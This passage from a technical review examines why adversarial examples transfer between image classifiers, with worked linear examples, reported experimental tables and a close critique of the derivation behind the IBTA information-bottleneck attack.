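If shared features cause transfer, an attacker should do better with a surrogate that shares more features with likely targets. Stevinson and colleagues cite some support for this from Wiedeman and Wang (2022), who found that making networks' features less correlated reduces transfer between them.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, proposes using a slightly robust network, one adversarially trained against small perturbations only, as a better surrogate for targeted attacks, which usually transfer poorly between architectures. Most targets are ordinary networks that rely heavily on non-robust features. The same researchers had argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that these features are entangled with robust ones. Crawford and colleagues read this to mean that robust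 features are partly made up of non-robust ones. If so, an attack that alters a robust feature will also alter many of the patterns that ordinary networks use. Crawford and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that different architectures become more alike as they become more robust.

Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest why a little robustness in a surrogate may help more than a lot. The perturbation needed to alter the features of their adversarially trained network was about four times as large as for an ordinary one. At 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the robust network scored as bugs, compared with 0.2% on the ordinary network. Even at 16/255, the usual limit in transfer studies, the robust network's share was about a quarter. A surrogate can therefore be so robust that the permitted perturbation is too small to alter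 its features, and attacks then succeed more often through faults that other networks do not have. This remains an inference, because Crawford and colleagues scored each attack on copies of the network under attack and did not try the images on ordinary targets. If it holds, the best amount of robustness in a surrogate depends on the perturbation limit, and experiments that use different limits or different degrees of adversarial training could disagree about whether robust surrogates help.

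## Why less dependence on the image might improve transfer

An attacker with one surrogate can compute its gradients but cannot tell which of the features behind them other networks share. Nakkiran compared ten more networks to find out. Qi and colleagues propose a guide that takes less computation. They reason that a perturbation tailored closely to one image relies partly on noise and unstable detail in that image. An attack that discourages such tailoring should rely instead on the features that matter most for classification, which other classifiers are likely to use as well.

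They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. An image contains features tied to its class and also incidental detail, such as noise, lighting and background.
2. Separately trained classifiers agree more on the class features than on the incidental detail.
3. A perturbation that cannot depend on the incidental detail, yet still fools the surrogate, must act on class features.
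4. Other classifiers use those class features too, so the perturbation will fool them as well.

A perturbation can depend little on the image without acting on class features. It depends on a detail of the image if the attacker would have chosen a different perturbation had that detail been different, and mutual information measures this dependence. For example, an attacker who adds the same faint checkerboard to every photograph uses no information about any of them. If the checkerboard fools the surrogate, it does so through the surrogate's response to checkerboards, which may have nothing to do with any class.

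There is still some evidence for the intuition. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that attacks transfer less well when the surrogate's loss is rough around the image, so that its gradient changes sharply between neighbouring points. They therefore add different random noise to many copies of the image, compute the gradient for each copy and step along the average, which cancels the parts of the gradient that change sign from copy to copy and keeps the parts that persist. They report better transfer on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Averaging removes only the dependence on the image's exact pixel values, so the perturbation can still depend on everything the photograph shows. The penalty in IBTA is meant to reduce that dependence too.

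### Three meanings of "invariant"

Qi and colleagues call the features they want to attack "invariant", and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

They call a feature invariant if it is closely tied to the class, as opposed to noise and instability. Such a feature is *class-stable*, meaning that it appears in most images of the class, however much the images differ otherwise.

Elsewhere, "invariant" describes a feature that survives a change to a single image, here called *transformation-stable*. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (Zhai and Zhang, 2021) treats invariance as insensitivity to nuisances such as translation, rotation and occlusion. Several transfer attacks are named for this meaning, including the translation-invariant and scale-invariant methods that Qi and colleagues use as baselines.

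Transfer depends on whether a feature is stable across trained models, that is, whether it is shared in the sense of the previous section. Writers often conflate this meaning with the others. In their review, Wang and colleagues describe the field as moving towards "shared, invariant feature representations", as if the two properties always went together.

A feature can be class-stable without being transformation-stable or shared. Suppose every horse photograph in one training set has the same small watermark in a corner. The watermark is class-stable within that set, but cropping removes it, so it is not transformation-stable. A classifier trained on photographs without the watermark would not learn to use it, so it is not shared. A feature can also be transformation-stable without being class-stable. The grass behind a dog survives shifts, rotations and added noise, but many photographs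 of dogs have no grass.

A penalty on dependence on the image, given the label, can at best push a perturbation towards features that are stable across the images of a class. Transfer requires features that different models share, so the argument needs a reason to think that class-stable features are also shared. The only support for this in the four steps is the claim that classifiers agree more on class features than on incidental detail. Because that claim is only comparative, it could be true even if two classifiers rely mostly on different class features.

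### A worked example with two linear classifiers

A small example shows when the argument works and when it fails. Suppose each image contains three patterns with strengths s, u and v. The patterns are at right angles in pixel space and each has length 1, so a perturbation that changes the strengths by a, b and d has length √(a² + b² + d²). The attacker can use any perturbation of length up to 3. Every image in class +1 has s = 1 and u = v = ½, and in class −1 all three strengths have the opposite sign. Everything else in the image varies freely.

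The surrogate computes s + 2u and the target computes s + 2v, and each predicts the sign of its result. The margin is the result multiplied by the correct label. The margin starts at 2 on both models, and an attack fools a model when it pushes that model's margin below zero.

The surrogate's margin falls fastest along its own weights, 1 for s and 2 for u. For an image of class +1 the best perturbation of length 3 is therefore

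ε = −(3/√5) · (1, 2, 0) ≈ (−1.34, −2.68, 0).

It lowers the surrogate's margin by 1.34 + 2 × 2.68 ≈ 6.71, to −4.71. The target does not use u, so its margin falls by only 1.34, to 0.66. The attack does not transfer, because the target still classifies the image correctly.

Every image of class +1 gets this same perturbation, and every image of class −1 gets its negative. Given the label, the perturbation carries no information about the image, so a penalty on that information is already zero. The perturbation (−3, 0, 0) is within the same limit and would transfer, because it lowers both margins by 3, to −1. Its penalty is also zero, so only the attack loss distinguishes the two. That loss favours the perturbation that fails to transfer, which lowers the source model's margin by 6.71 rather than 3.

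The surrogate could instead be s + 2c(x)u, where c(x) is +1 or −1 depending on some detail of the image. For instance, u might measure how much brighter an outline is than its surroundings, and c(x) might be +1 on a dark background and −1 on a light one. In class +1, u is ½ on dark backgrounds and −½ on light ones, so the margin is still 2. We assume that half the images in each class have dark backgrounds and half have light ones, and that the perturbation is too small to change c(x).

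With no constraint, the best perturbation for class +1 is (−1.34, −2.68c(x), 0). It again lowers the target's margin by only 1.34, but its second entry reveals the background, so the perturbation carries one bit of information about the image beyond the label.

If the perturbation may not depend on the image, every image of class +1 receives the same perturbation (−a, −b, 0). The surrogate's margin then falls by a + 2b on dark backgrounds and by a − 2b on light ones. The average drop is a, so changing u does not affect the average margin, and the best choice is a = 3 and b = 0. Both margins then fall by 3, and the attack transfers.

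Here the four-step argument amounts to a proof. For the fixed perturbation to fool the surrogate on both kinds of background, a + 2b and a − 2b must both exceed 2. Their average, a, must then exceed 2 as well, and that is exactly the fall needed to fool the target. The condition that the perturbation "still fools the surrogate" does much of the work, and an attack may meet it only in part. If one background is more common than the other and the attacker maximises the average fall in the surrogate's margin, some of the budget goes back to u:

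| Share of dark backgrounds | Information about the image in the unconstrained perturbation, given the label | Fall in the target's margin with a fixed perturbation | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 3.00 | Yes |
| 75% | 0.811 bits | 2.12 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 1.59 | No |
| 100% | 0 | 1.34 | No |

In the rows for 75% and 90%, the fixed perturbation fools the surrogate on dark backgrounds but not on light ones. At 100%, the surrogate's use of u no longer varies, and the example returns to its starting case.

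The constraint therefore removes a surrogate-specific feature only as far as the surrogate's use of it varies from image to image. It keeps a feature that the surrogate uses in the same way throughout a class, even if no other model uses it.

### Whether surrogate-specific features vary with the image

Two models could plausibly rely on different but equally reliable signs of a class, in which case the constraint fails. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) proposes that much image data has this structure, which it calls multi-view. In its thought experiment, each class has two features of its own. In 80% of the images both are present and either is enough to identify the class, while in the other 20% some are missing. A network that has learned only one of the two can still classify most images correctly. As evidence from real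 networks, the paper shows ten separately trained ResNet-34s that detect cars "through different reasonings". If headlights and wheels both identify cars, a network that relies on headlights and one that relies on wheels have found different class-stable features.

He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, measured how much of an ordinary perturbation is specific to one network. Their method, on CIFAR-10, was as follows:

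1. Train ten ResNet-18s from different random starting weights.
2. Attack the first network with ten steps of I-FGSM to get a perturbation for an image.
3. Attack the average of the other nine to get a second perturbation for the same image, which should contain little that is peculiar to any one network.
4. Subtract from the first perturbation its component along the second. What remains is the network-specific part.
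5. Try each perturbation on five more ResNet-18s that played no part in making it.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate on the first network | Fooling rate on five new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the first network | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| From the average of the other nine | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Network-specific part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The network-specific part fools the first network almost as often as the perturbation from the other nine does, but fools new networks only a third as often. It also makes up most of the original perturbation. When He and colleagues wrote the original as a sum of the two directions, the network-specific one had a weight of 1.32 and the common one 0.39. When they weighted the two 1.5 to 1 in favour of the common direction and moved every pixel value by the full limit, the success rate on new networks rose from 51.0% to 62.8%, while the rate on the first network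 fell only from 69.8% to 69.4%.

They then repeated the subtraction across four architectures to isolate the part specific to each one. The GoogLeNet part fooled new copies of GoogLeNet on 44.8% of images and the other three architectures on 26.2%. For ResNet-18 the gap was narrower, at 36.9% and 30.3%. These networks were trained for only ten epochs, so the exact rates may not hold for fully trained ones.

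The networks in the first experiment differed only in their random starting weights, so something in a single training run produces most of what an attack exploits. This fits the shared-feature explanation, but it leaves open whether the network-specific part varies with the image, and IBTA depends on the answer. He and colleagues computed that part separately for each image and tried it only on that image. One test would be to take the network-specific part from one photograph of a dog and add it to others. If it still fooled the first network, a constraint on information could not remove it. He and colleagues mention universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, as a direction for further work.

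Indirect evidence favours Qi and colleagues. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, random crops, rotations and colour changes undid nearly all the adversarial examples built not to transfer, and almost none of the ordinary ones. This suggests that many network-specific faults depend on the precise image and would not survive as a fixed perturbation. However, those faults came from an attack designed to find them, and the surrogate-specific part of an ordinary perturbation may be more robust, especially the part that comes from the architecture.

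### When classifiers share class features

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that transfer depends mainly on the relationship between the surrogate and the target, and that neither the attack nor the target alone explains it. Shared pretraining was associated with high transfer. The most relevant kind of similarity also varied by attack, with a common backbone mattering more under one and common pretraining and training data mattering more under another. If that is right, whether a feature of an image is shared depends on which models are compared, and a property of the perturbation alone, such as its mutual information with the image, can predict transfer only on average over likely targets.

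Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Wu and colleagues ran an iterative attack on ImageNet networks and found that examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, while examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in 15.9%. They argue that similarity between two models cannot be the whole explanation, since it is the same in both directions. The linear example suggests one way shared features could produce the imbalance. An attack on a classifier that uses only s lowers the margin of the classifier s + 2u by 3, because the whole budget goes into the feature they share. An attack in the other direction puts most of its budget into u and lowers the margin of s by only 1.34. A good surrogate would then rely little on features that its targets don't use.

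Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike in where they are sensitive to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the image regions where different classifiers are sensitive. The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary and a robust one. It was consistently positive between robust networks, even across architectures, and transfer rates followed the same pattern. Among the robust networks, plain PGD transferred about as well as the strongest attack tested that was designed for transfer. The near-zero similarity between ordinary networks is hard to reconcile with the high transfer rates others have found between some of them, such as the rates above 90% that Wu and colleagues measured between VGG-13 and VGG-16. However, those two architectures are closely related, and the similarity measure may also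 miss some of what ordinary networks have in common.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) directly tested how adversarial training affects transfer. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a momentum attack designed to transfer, at the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

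| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The results within each column can be compared fairly because the targets are the same. Robust surrogates did somewhat better against ordinary targets and far better against robust ones. Their perturbations therefore transferred well at this limit with the amount of adversarial training that Awad and colleagues used. The measurements by Crawford and colleagues had raised the possibility that robust surrogates would be too hard to attack for this to happen.

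Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives different networks similar robust features. But they trained all their robust networks with a single procedure and took the ordinary ones pretrained from a public collection, so part of the similarity may come from the shared training procedure.

The argument behind IBTA depends on the inference that class-stable features are also shared between models. These results support that inference most for robust networks and least for ordinary networks of different designs. Transfer experiments, including those of Qi and colleagues, usually use ordinary networks as surrogates.

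### Information bottlenecks on a representation

The idea that less information brings more invariance comes from research on representations, the internal summaries that a network computes from its input. In that research, the summary Z that the information bottleneck compresses is a layer of the network itself.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) proves a link between this kind of compression and invariance. Let N be a nuisance, something that affects the image but is independent of the label, and let Z be sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the image has about the label. Then

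I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

Z depends on the nuisance and the label only through the image. Since the nuisance and the label are independent, Z's information about one plus its information about the other is at most I(Z;X). Because Z is sufficient, its information about the label equals I(X;Y), so its information about the nuisance is at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). In the earlier example of an image made of a shape bit and a background bit, a representation that keeps both has I(Z;X) = 2, so it can carry at most 1 bit about the background. One that keeps only the shape has I(Z;X) = 1, so it can carry no information about the background.

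This guarantee applies only within one model, and it does not determine which class features the representation keeps. In the linear example, s, u and v each determine the label. A representation made of u alone is sufficient and contains no unnecessary information, and the same is true of one made of v alone. Two networks could therefore both solve the bottleneck problem perfectly without sharing any features.

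The guarantee also does not carry over to perturbations. A bottleneck on a representation changes the network, because the weights must be trained to discard part of the input. IBTA leaves the surrogate unchanged and only limits how much the perturbation can differ between images of the same class. The proof also requires Z to keep all the information about the label, and a perturbation meets no comparable condition because it only has to cause a mistake.

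Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, use a bottleneck to sort the features of a trained network. They add random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network. For each image, they adjust the amount of noise per channel, balancing the loss on the correct label against a KL divergence that keeps the noisy channel close to its natural variation. A channel counts as robust if it tolerates more noise than the largest natural variance in the layer, and as non-robust otherwise. They then pass only one group of channels to the rest of the network and measure the network's accuracy. The figures below are for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

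| Images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.7% | 99.9% | 34.8% |
| Attacked with PGD | 44.7% | 99.4% | 20.6% |

The robust channels' 99.9% accuracy under attack is suspicious because it is far above the full network's accuracy on unaltered images. The procedure uses each image's correct label to sort the channels, so it can select those that happen to favour the right answer, and these still favour it after the attack. The separation shows that such channels exist for most images, but a classifier could not find them this way without the label. On ordinarily trained networks, the method did not separate the two groups cleanly, and the channels it classified as non-robust were the more accurate ones.

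Kim and colleagues also built an attack from the sorted channels. Strengthening the gradient of the non-robust channels cut the network's accuracy to 27.4%, and strengthening that of the robust channels cut it to 35.9%. Targeting non-robust features is compatible with Qi and colleagues' recommendation that the perturbation rely on invariant features, because the two groups use "invariant" differently. Kim and colleagues describe robust features as invariant to adversarial perturbation. A non-robust feature can still be tied closely to a class, as the relabelling experiments showed, and would then be invariant in Qi and colleagues' sense. The goals differ too, since Kim and colleagues attacked the network whose gradients they used and did not measure transfer.

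Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, connect bottlenecks with adversarial training. One difficulty they had to deal with is that robust networks are almost invertible: starting from random pixels and adjusting them until the representation matches, one can recover a recognisable copy of the original image. Such a representation seems to have discarded very little, and for an exactly invertible map the mutual information between image and representation is infinite. Terzi and colleagues therefore turn to Fisher information, which measures how much the representation changes when the image changes slightly. For a perturbation of small length r, the largest change they can cause, measured as a KL divergence, is about

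(r²/2) · λ,

where λ is the sensitivity of the representation in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training penalises this worst case and so lowers the Fisher information. Terzi and colleagues show that this also reduces what they call effective information, the part of a representation's information about the image that survives noise in the network's weights. In that sense adversarial training compresses the input much as a bottleneck does, although the details remain recoverable.

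Random noise is a much weaker substitute because it replaces λ with the average sensitivity over all directions. If the representation of a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, were sensitive in only one direction, random noise would produce on average 1/3,072 of the change produced by the worst perturbation of the same length. This may explain why Zhai and Zhang found that bottleneck methods based on random noise compress nuisance information well but do much less to resist attacks.

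In the title of their paper, Terzi and colleagues use "transferability" to mean reusing a trained network's features on a new task, not the transfer of attacks. They kept the features and retrained little more than the final linear layer. Features from a robust CIFAR-10 network reached 58.3% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary network. On tasks close to the original one, the ordinary network did better. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the ordinary one reached 88.4% on dog breeds and the robust one 66.3%. Neither result shows whether a perturbation made on one of these networks would fool another classifier.

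## Turning the information constraint into an attack

The attacks described so far follow the gradient of a loss, and nobody has a formula for the mutual information between perturbations and photographs that would supply such a gradient. Qi and colleagues, who published IBTA as a five-page letter in *IEEE Signal Processing Letters*, therefore swap it for something the surrogate can compute. Their derivation passes through these quantities:

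1. the information that the perturbation carries about the image;
2. the information that the surrogate's output carries about the image;
3. the KL divergence between the surrogate's output on one image and its output on other images;
4. the KL divergence between the surrogate's output on one image and its output on a noisy copy of it.

An attacker can compute the last quantity by running the surrogate twice. But each replacement loses part of the original meaning, and the last quantity no longer depends on how the attacker chose the perturbation.

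### The objective

Let A be the attack loss, written so that lower is better for the attacker. It equals −J(x + ε, y) in an untargeted attack and J(x + ε, y*) in a targeted one. IBTA starts from the objective

minimise A + w · I(E;X|Yₐ),

where w sets how much the constraint counts relative to the attack. Yₐ is the adversarial label. In a targeted attack it is the chosen target, and in an untargeted attack it is a wrong label that depends on the image.

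The choice of label affects what the penalty discourages. The argument in the previous section let a perturbation vary freely with the image's own class. But if an attacker targets "frog" for every photograph, Yₐ never varies, and I(E;X|Yₐ) equals I(E;X). An attacker who used one pattern for all dogs and another for all cats would then be penalized for one bit of information, assuming equal numbers of each. That may be undesirable, since turning a dog into a frog could require suppressing different features from turning a cat into one.

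Mutual information describes how perturbations are chosen across many images. It is zero for a single photograph and its perturbation, because neither varies. IBTA attacks images one at a time, so it needs a substitute that is meaningful for a single image.

### Replacing the perturbation with the output

Let Zₐ be the surrogate's output on the perturbed image. Qi and colleagues assume that, given the adversarial label, the image influences the output only through the perturbation:

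X → E → Zₐ.

The data-processing inequality would then give

I(E;X|Yₐ) ≥ I(X;Zₐ|Yₐ).

With everything conditioned on the label, the chain rule behind that inequality reads:

I(X;E|Yₐ) + I(X;Zₐ|E,Yₐ) = I(X;Zₐ|Yₐ) + I(X;E|Zₐ,Yₐ).

The assumed chain makes the second term on the left zero, which gives the inequality. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves the unconditional version in the same way.

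In the printed derivation of IBTA, the two terms that condition on E and on Zₐ are swapped. A small example shows that the order matters. Let X consist of two fair bits, let E copy both and Zₐ copy only the first, and let the label be constant. E then carries 2 bits about X, and Zₐ carries 1. E adds 1 bit when Zₐ is known, but Zₐ adds nothing when E is known. The correct identity gives 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, whereas the printed version gives 2 + 1 = 1 + 0. The printed version would also reverse the inequality, making the output's information an upper bound. Since Qi and colleagues use it as a lower bound, the swap looks like a typesetting or copying error, and correcting it leaves their argument unchanged.

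### The image also reaches the output directly

The assumed chain is a more serious problem. The surrogate receives x + ε, so the image influences the output directly as well as through the perturbation. Even someone who knows the perturbation exactly will usually see different outputs on different images. The term I(X;Zₐ|E,Yₐ) is therefore not zero in general, and the correct relation is

I(X;E|Yₐ) = I(X;Zₐ|Yₐ) + I(X;E|Zₐ,Yₐ) − I(X;Zₐ|E,Yₐ).

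The inequality fails whenever the last term is larger than the one before it.

A constant perturbation is the simplest counterexample. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern to every photograph, aiming for "frog". Half the photographs are bright and half are dim. The surrogate gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the bright ones and 0.6 on the dim ones, and the rest goes to one other class. If Zₐ is a class drawn from these probabilities, it is "frog" with an overall probability of 0.75, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether a photograph is bright or dim reduces the average entropy to 0.720 bits. The output therefore carries 0.091 bits about the image while the perturbation carries none, so the supposed lower bound is larger than the quantity it is meant to bound.

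A different chain does hold, because the surrogate sees only the sum:

X → X + E → Zₐ.

It implies that the output carries no more information about the original image than the perturbed image does. That is true but doesn't help here, because a change of at most 16 levels per pixel value leaves nearly everything in a photograph recognisable. The perturbed image therefore carries a lot of information about the original, however the attacker chose the perturbation.

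### Lowering a lower bound

Even if the inequality held, minimising its right-hand side would not necessarily reduce the left-hand side, because the right-hand side is only a lower bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) make this point about mutual information generally in *CLUB*. Lower bounds suit tasks that maximise mutual information, such as learning informative representations, but tasks that minimise it need an upper bound.

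The gap can be large in a targeted attack. Suppose the attacker uses one pattern on bright photographs and another on dim ones, and each pattern raises the probability of "frog" to 0.99. The table compares this attack with the constant perturbation.

| Perturbation | Surrogate's probability for "frog" | Information the perturbation carries about the image | Information the output carries about the image |
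|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern on every image | 0.9 on bright images, 0.6 on dim ones | 0 | 0.09 bits |
| One pattern for bright images, another for dim ones | 0.99 on every image | 1 bit | 0 |

The original objective assigns the lower penalty to the constant pattern, but after the replacement the lower penalty goes to the tailored one.

Any targeted attack that succeeds with high confidence also limits the information the output carries about the image. With a thousand classes and an average probability of 0.99 on the target, the output's entropy is at most 0.18 bits, so it can carry no more than that about the image. The attack loss alone achieves this, however specific each perturbation is to its image.

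### From a second image to a noisy copy

The next replacement makes the output's information computable. For a fixed adversarial label, mutual information is the average divergence between the output on one image and the output averaged over all images with that label:

I(X;Zₐ|Yₐ = yₐ) = average over x of D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|yₐ) ).

Here p(z|x) is the surrogate's class probabilities for the perturbed image x. Finding p(z|yₐ) would require drawing other images x′ from p(x′|yₐ), perturbing them and averaging the surrogate's outputs. Qi and colleagues replace p(x′|yₐ) with p(x′), the distribution of all images.

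The two distributions are the same only if the adversarial label is independent of the image. The label is independent when every image has the same target or when the attacker picks targets at random. In an untargeted attack, it usually depends on what the image shows. For example, a classifier might label a perturbed photograph of a husky as a wolf, but it probably wouldn't give that label to a perturbed photograph of a teapot.

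Suppose a set has equal numbers of dog and cat images, and an untargeted attack makes the surrogate give "cat" a probability of 0.99 on every dog and "dog" a probability of 0.99 on every cat. The output never varies among images with the same adversarial label, so it carries no information about the image beyond that label. But the average output over the whole set is half "cat" and half "dog", and each image's output diverges from that average by 0.92 bits. The substitution therefore adds a large penalty for variation between labels, which conditioning on the label was meant to allow.

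If an attacker did draw second images independently from the correct distribution, there would be a usable theorem. Cheng and colleagues prove that

I(X;Zₐ) ≤ average over x and x′ of D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x′) ),

where x and x′ are independent draws, and the same holds within each adversarial label. They write the right-hand side as a difference of two average log-probabilities, which comes to the same thing. For the constant perturbation in the table it equals 0.19 bits, about twice the true 0.09. Comparing outputs across different images would therefore give a genuine upper limit on the information in the output. It would not limit the information in the perturbation, because an upper bound on a lower bound places no limit on the quantity above it.

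In place of a second image, IBTA uses x′ = x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel value. This largely avoids the problem with p(x′), since a noisy photograph of a husky still shows a husky, but it also removes the comparison between different photographs. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, noise on 150,528 pixel values shifts their average brightness by only about 0.0003. The noisy copy is therefore almost exactly as bright as the original, so comparing the two cannot reveal that the attacker used one pattern for bright photographs and another for dim ones.

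IBTA also applies the same perturbation to the image and its noisy copy, then compares the surrogate's outputs. This measures how stable the surrogate's output is near one perturbed image. To measure how much the perturbation ε depends on the image, the attacker would have to run the attack again on the noisy copy and compare the two perturbations.

### The loss and the algorithm

The final loss has two parts, one for the attack and one for the constraint, with weights λ and γ. Only the balance between the parts affects the direction of a gradient-sign step, because multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant leaves every sign unchanged. With w again standing for the relative weight of the constraint, the loss is

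A + w · D( p(z|x + ε) ‖ p(z|x + n + ε) ),

where p(z|·) now denotes the surrogate's probabilities for exactly the input shown. Built on the plain iterative attack, the method runs as follows:

1. Choose the limit r, the number of steps T, the noise level σ and the weights. Start from the clean image, x₀ = x, and set the step size to α = r/T.
2. Feed the current image xₜ to the surrogate and store its class probabilities.
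3. Draw noise n, feed xₜ + n to the surrogate and store those probabilities too.
4. Compute the attack loss from the probabilities for xₜ, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Add them with their weights.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the pixel values of xₜ.
6. Move each pixel value by α in the direction that lowers the total.
7. Clip any value outside the valid range, and return to step 2 until T steps are complete.
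8. Submit the finished image to the target.

Without the noisy copy and the KL term, this attack is I-FGSM. The constraint roughly doubles the computation per step, because the surrogate processes two images. It changes the direction a pixel moves only when its weighted gradient is large enough to reverse the sign of the total gradient. If, for one pixel value, the attack loss has a gradient of −5 and the divergence has a gradient of +2, then giving the divergence a weight of w makes the total gradient −5 + 2w. For any w below 2.5, the pixel moves as it would in I-FGSM.

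The method does not need to estimate mutual information, though Qi and colleagues estimate it separately for analysis, using a neural network called MINE.

### What the noise term penalises

A second-order expansion shows what the KL term does when the noise is weak. Let pₖ be the probability that the surrogate gives to class k on the perturbed image, and let gₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the pixels. Adding n changes log pₖ by about gₖ · n plus a term for curvature. Substituted into the KL divergence, this gives

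D ≈ −Σ pₖ (gₖ · n) − ½ Σ pₖ nᵀHₖn,

where Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of log pₖ. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Since pₖgₖ is the gradient of pₖ, the first sum vanishes. The second derivatives of the probabilities also add up to zero, and this turns the second sum into squares of the first derivatives:

D ≈ ½ Σ pₖ (gₖ · n)².

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) expresses the same result as ½ nᵀFn, where F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. The network's second derivatives do not contribute at this order. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) proves that first derivatives alone also give the exact second-order term for language models. The result holds for either direction of the KL divergence, because the two directions differ only in higher-order terms.

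Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so the average of (gₖ · n)² is σ² times the squared length of gₖ. Averaging over the noise therefore gives

average D ≈ (σ²/2) · Σ pₖ ‖gₖ‖².

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) uses the same averaging step to show how input noise affects a general loss. IBTA's constraint therefore penalizes the local sensitivity of the surrogate's output. When the noise is weak, doubling σ has the same effect as quadrupling the constraint's weight.

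With two classes, the penalty takes a simpler form. Let p be the probability of one class and v the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The penalty is then

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖v‖².

The penalty can fall because the image moves to a region where the scores change slowly, which makes ‖v‖ small, or because the surrogate becomes more confident, which makes p(1 − p) small. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to about 0.01, so a perturbation can cut the penalty by a factor of about 25 without reducing ‖v‖.

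In the linear example from the previous section, the surrogate computed s + 2c(x)u, with c(x) set by the background, and the target computed s + 2v, where v is the strength of a third pattern. Suppose the surrogate assigns the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its margin. The squared gradient norm of its scores is 1 + 4 = 5 on either background, and weak noise does not change c(x).

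| Perturbation for class +1 | Depends on the background? | Surrogate's margin | Penalty, in units of σ²/2 | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.34, −2.68c(x), 0) | Yes | −4.71 | 0.044 | No |
| (−3, 0, 0) | No | −1 | 0.983 | Yes |

The penalty is about 22 times as large for the fixed perturbation as for the one that depends on the background. The background-dependent perturbation also has the better attack loss, so it has the better IBTA total at every weight. But the true information penalty, I(E;X|Y), would be one bit for the background-dependent perturbation and zero for the fixed one.

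The example isolates the effect of confidence, because the scores of a linear classifier change equally fast everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies, and the penalty can also steer the image towards regions where the gradient is smaller. The confidence effect will still oppose the attack until the image crosses the decision boundary and help it afterwards, because p(1 − p) peaks when the classes are equally likely.

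*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same divergence to train networks. The method looks for the small input change that alters the class probabilities most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that effect. The paper also defines a weaker version that uses random changes, which smooths the output equally in all directions. IBTA's term matches this random version, except that the attacker changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Training can make the network less sensitive around a given image, whereas IBTA can only search within the perturbation limit for an image around which the surrogate is already less sensitive.

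The expansion is only a rough guide at the noise level Qi and colleagues use because, as *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) stresses, it requires the input change to be very small. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 25.5 levels out of 255, while the usual perturbation limit is 16. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise has a typical length of about 39, compared with at most 24 for the perturbation. Over that distance, the probabilities may change in ways that local gradients do not predict. The KL term is still well defined, but at this noise level it tests whether the surrogate gives similar probabilities after a random input change larger than the attack's perturbation.

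### Which parts survive as a heuristic

This leaves an ordinary transfer attack with a penalty for instability under noise. There are independent reasons to expect the penalty to help. If a perturbation works only at one exact combination of pixel values, noise should weaken its effect and raise the KL term. Crawford and colleagues' non-transferring examples were similarly fragile under crops and rotations. Wu and colleagues improved transfer by averaging gradients over noisy copies, and Wang and colleagues report that adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss tend to transfer better.

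Wu and colleagues average over noisy copies of the image to find a direction that raises the mean loss, even if the outputs for those copies differ widely. IBTA penalises the difference between outputs directly, but computes its attack loss only on the image without noise. An attack could combine the two methods. A fair test of IBTA's constraint would therefore compare it with noise averaging at the same σ and the same number of surrogate evaluations.

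The link to information is much weaker. Low local sensitivity might accompany less image-specific perturbations, but the derivation does not establish this, and the opposite is true in the linear example. Better transfer from this loss would be evidence for the noise penalty. It would support the claim about information only if separate measurements showed that the perturbations depended less on their images and that this accounted for the improvement.

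One can limit that dependence without going through the surrogate's output. Cheng and colleagues describe an existing upper bound, due to Alemi and colleagues, that compares a conditional distribution with a fixed reference distribution. To apply it here, suppose the attacker computes a perturbation μ(x) for each image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to it. Let m be any perturbation shared by all images with the same label. Using a Gaussian centred on m as the reference gives

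I(E;X|Y) ≤ average of ‖μ(x) − m‖² / (2τ²), in nats.

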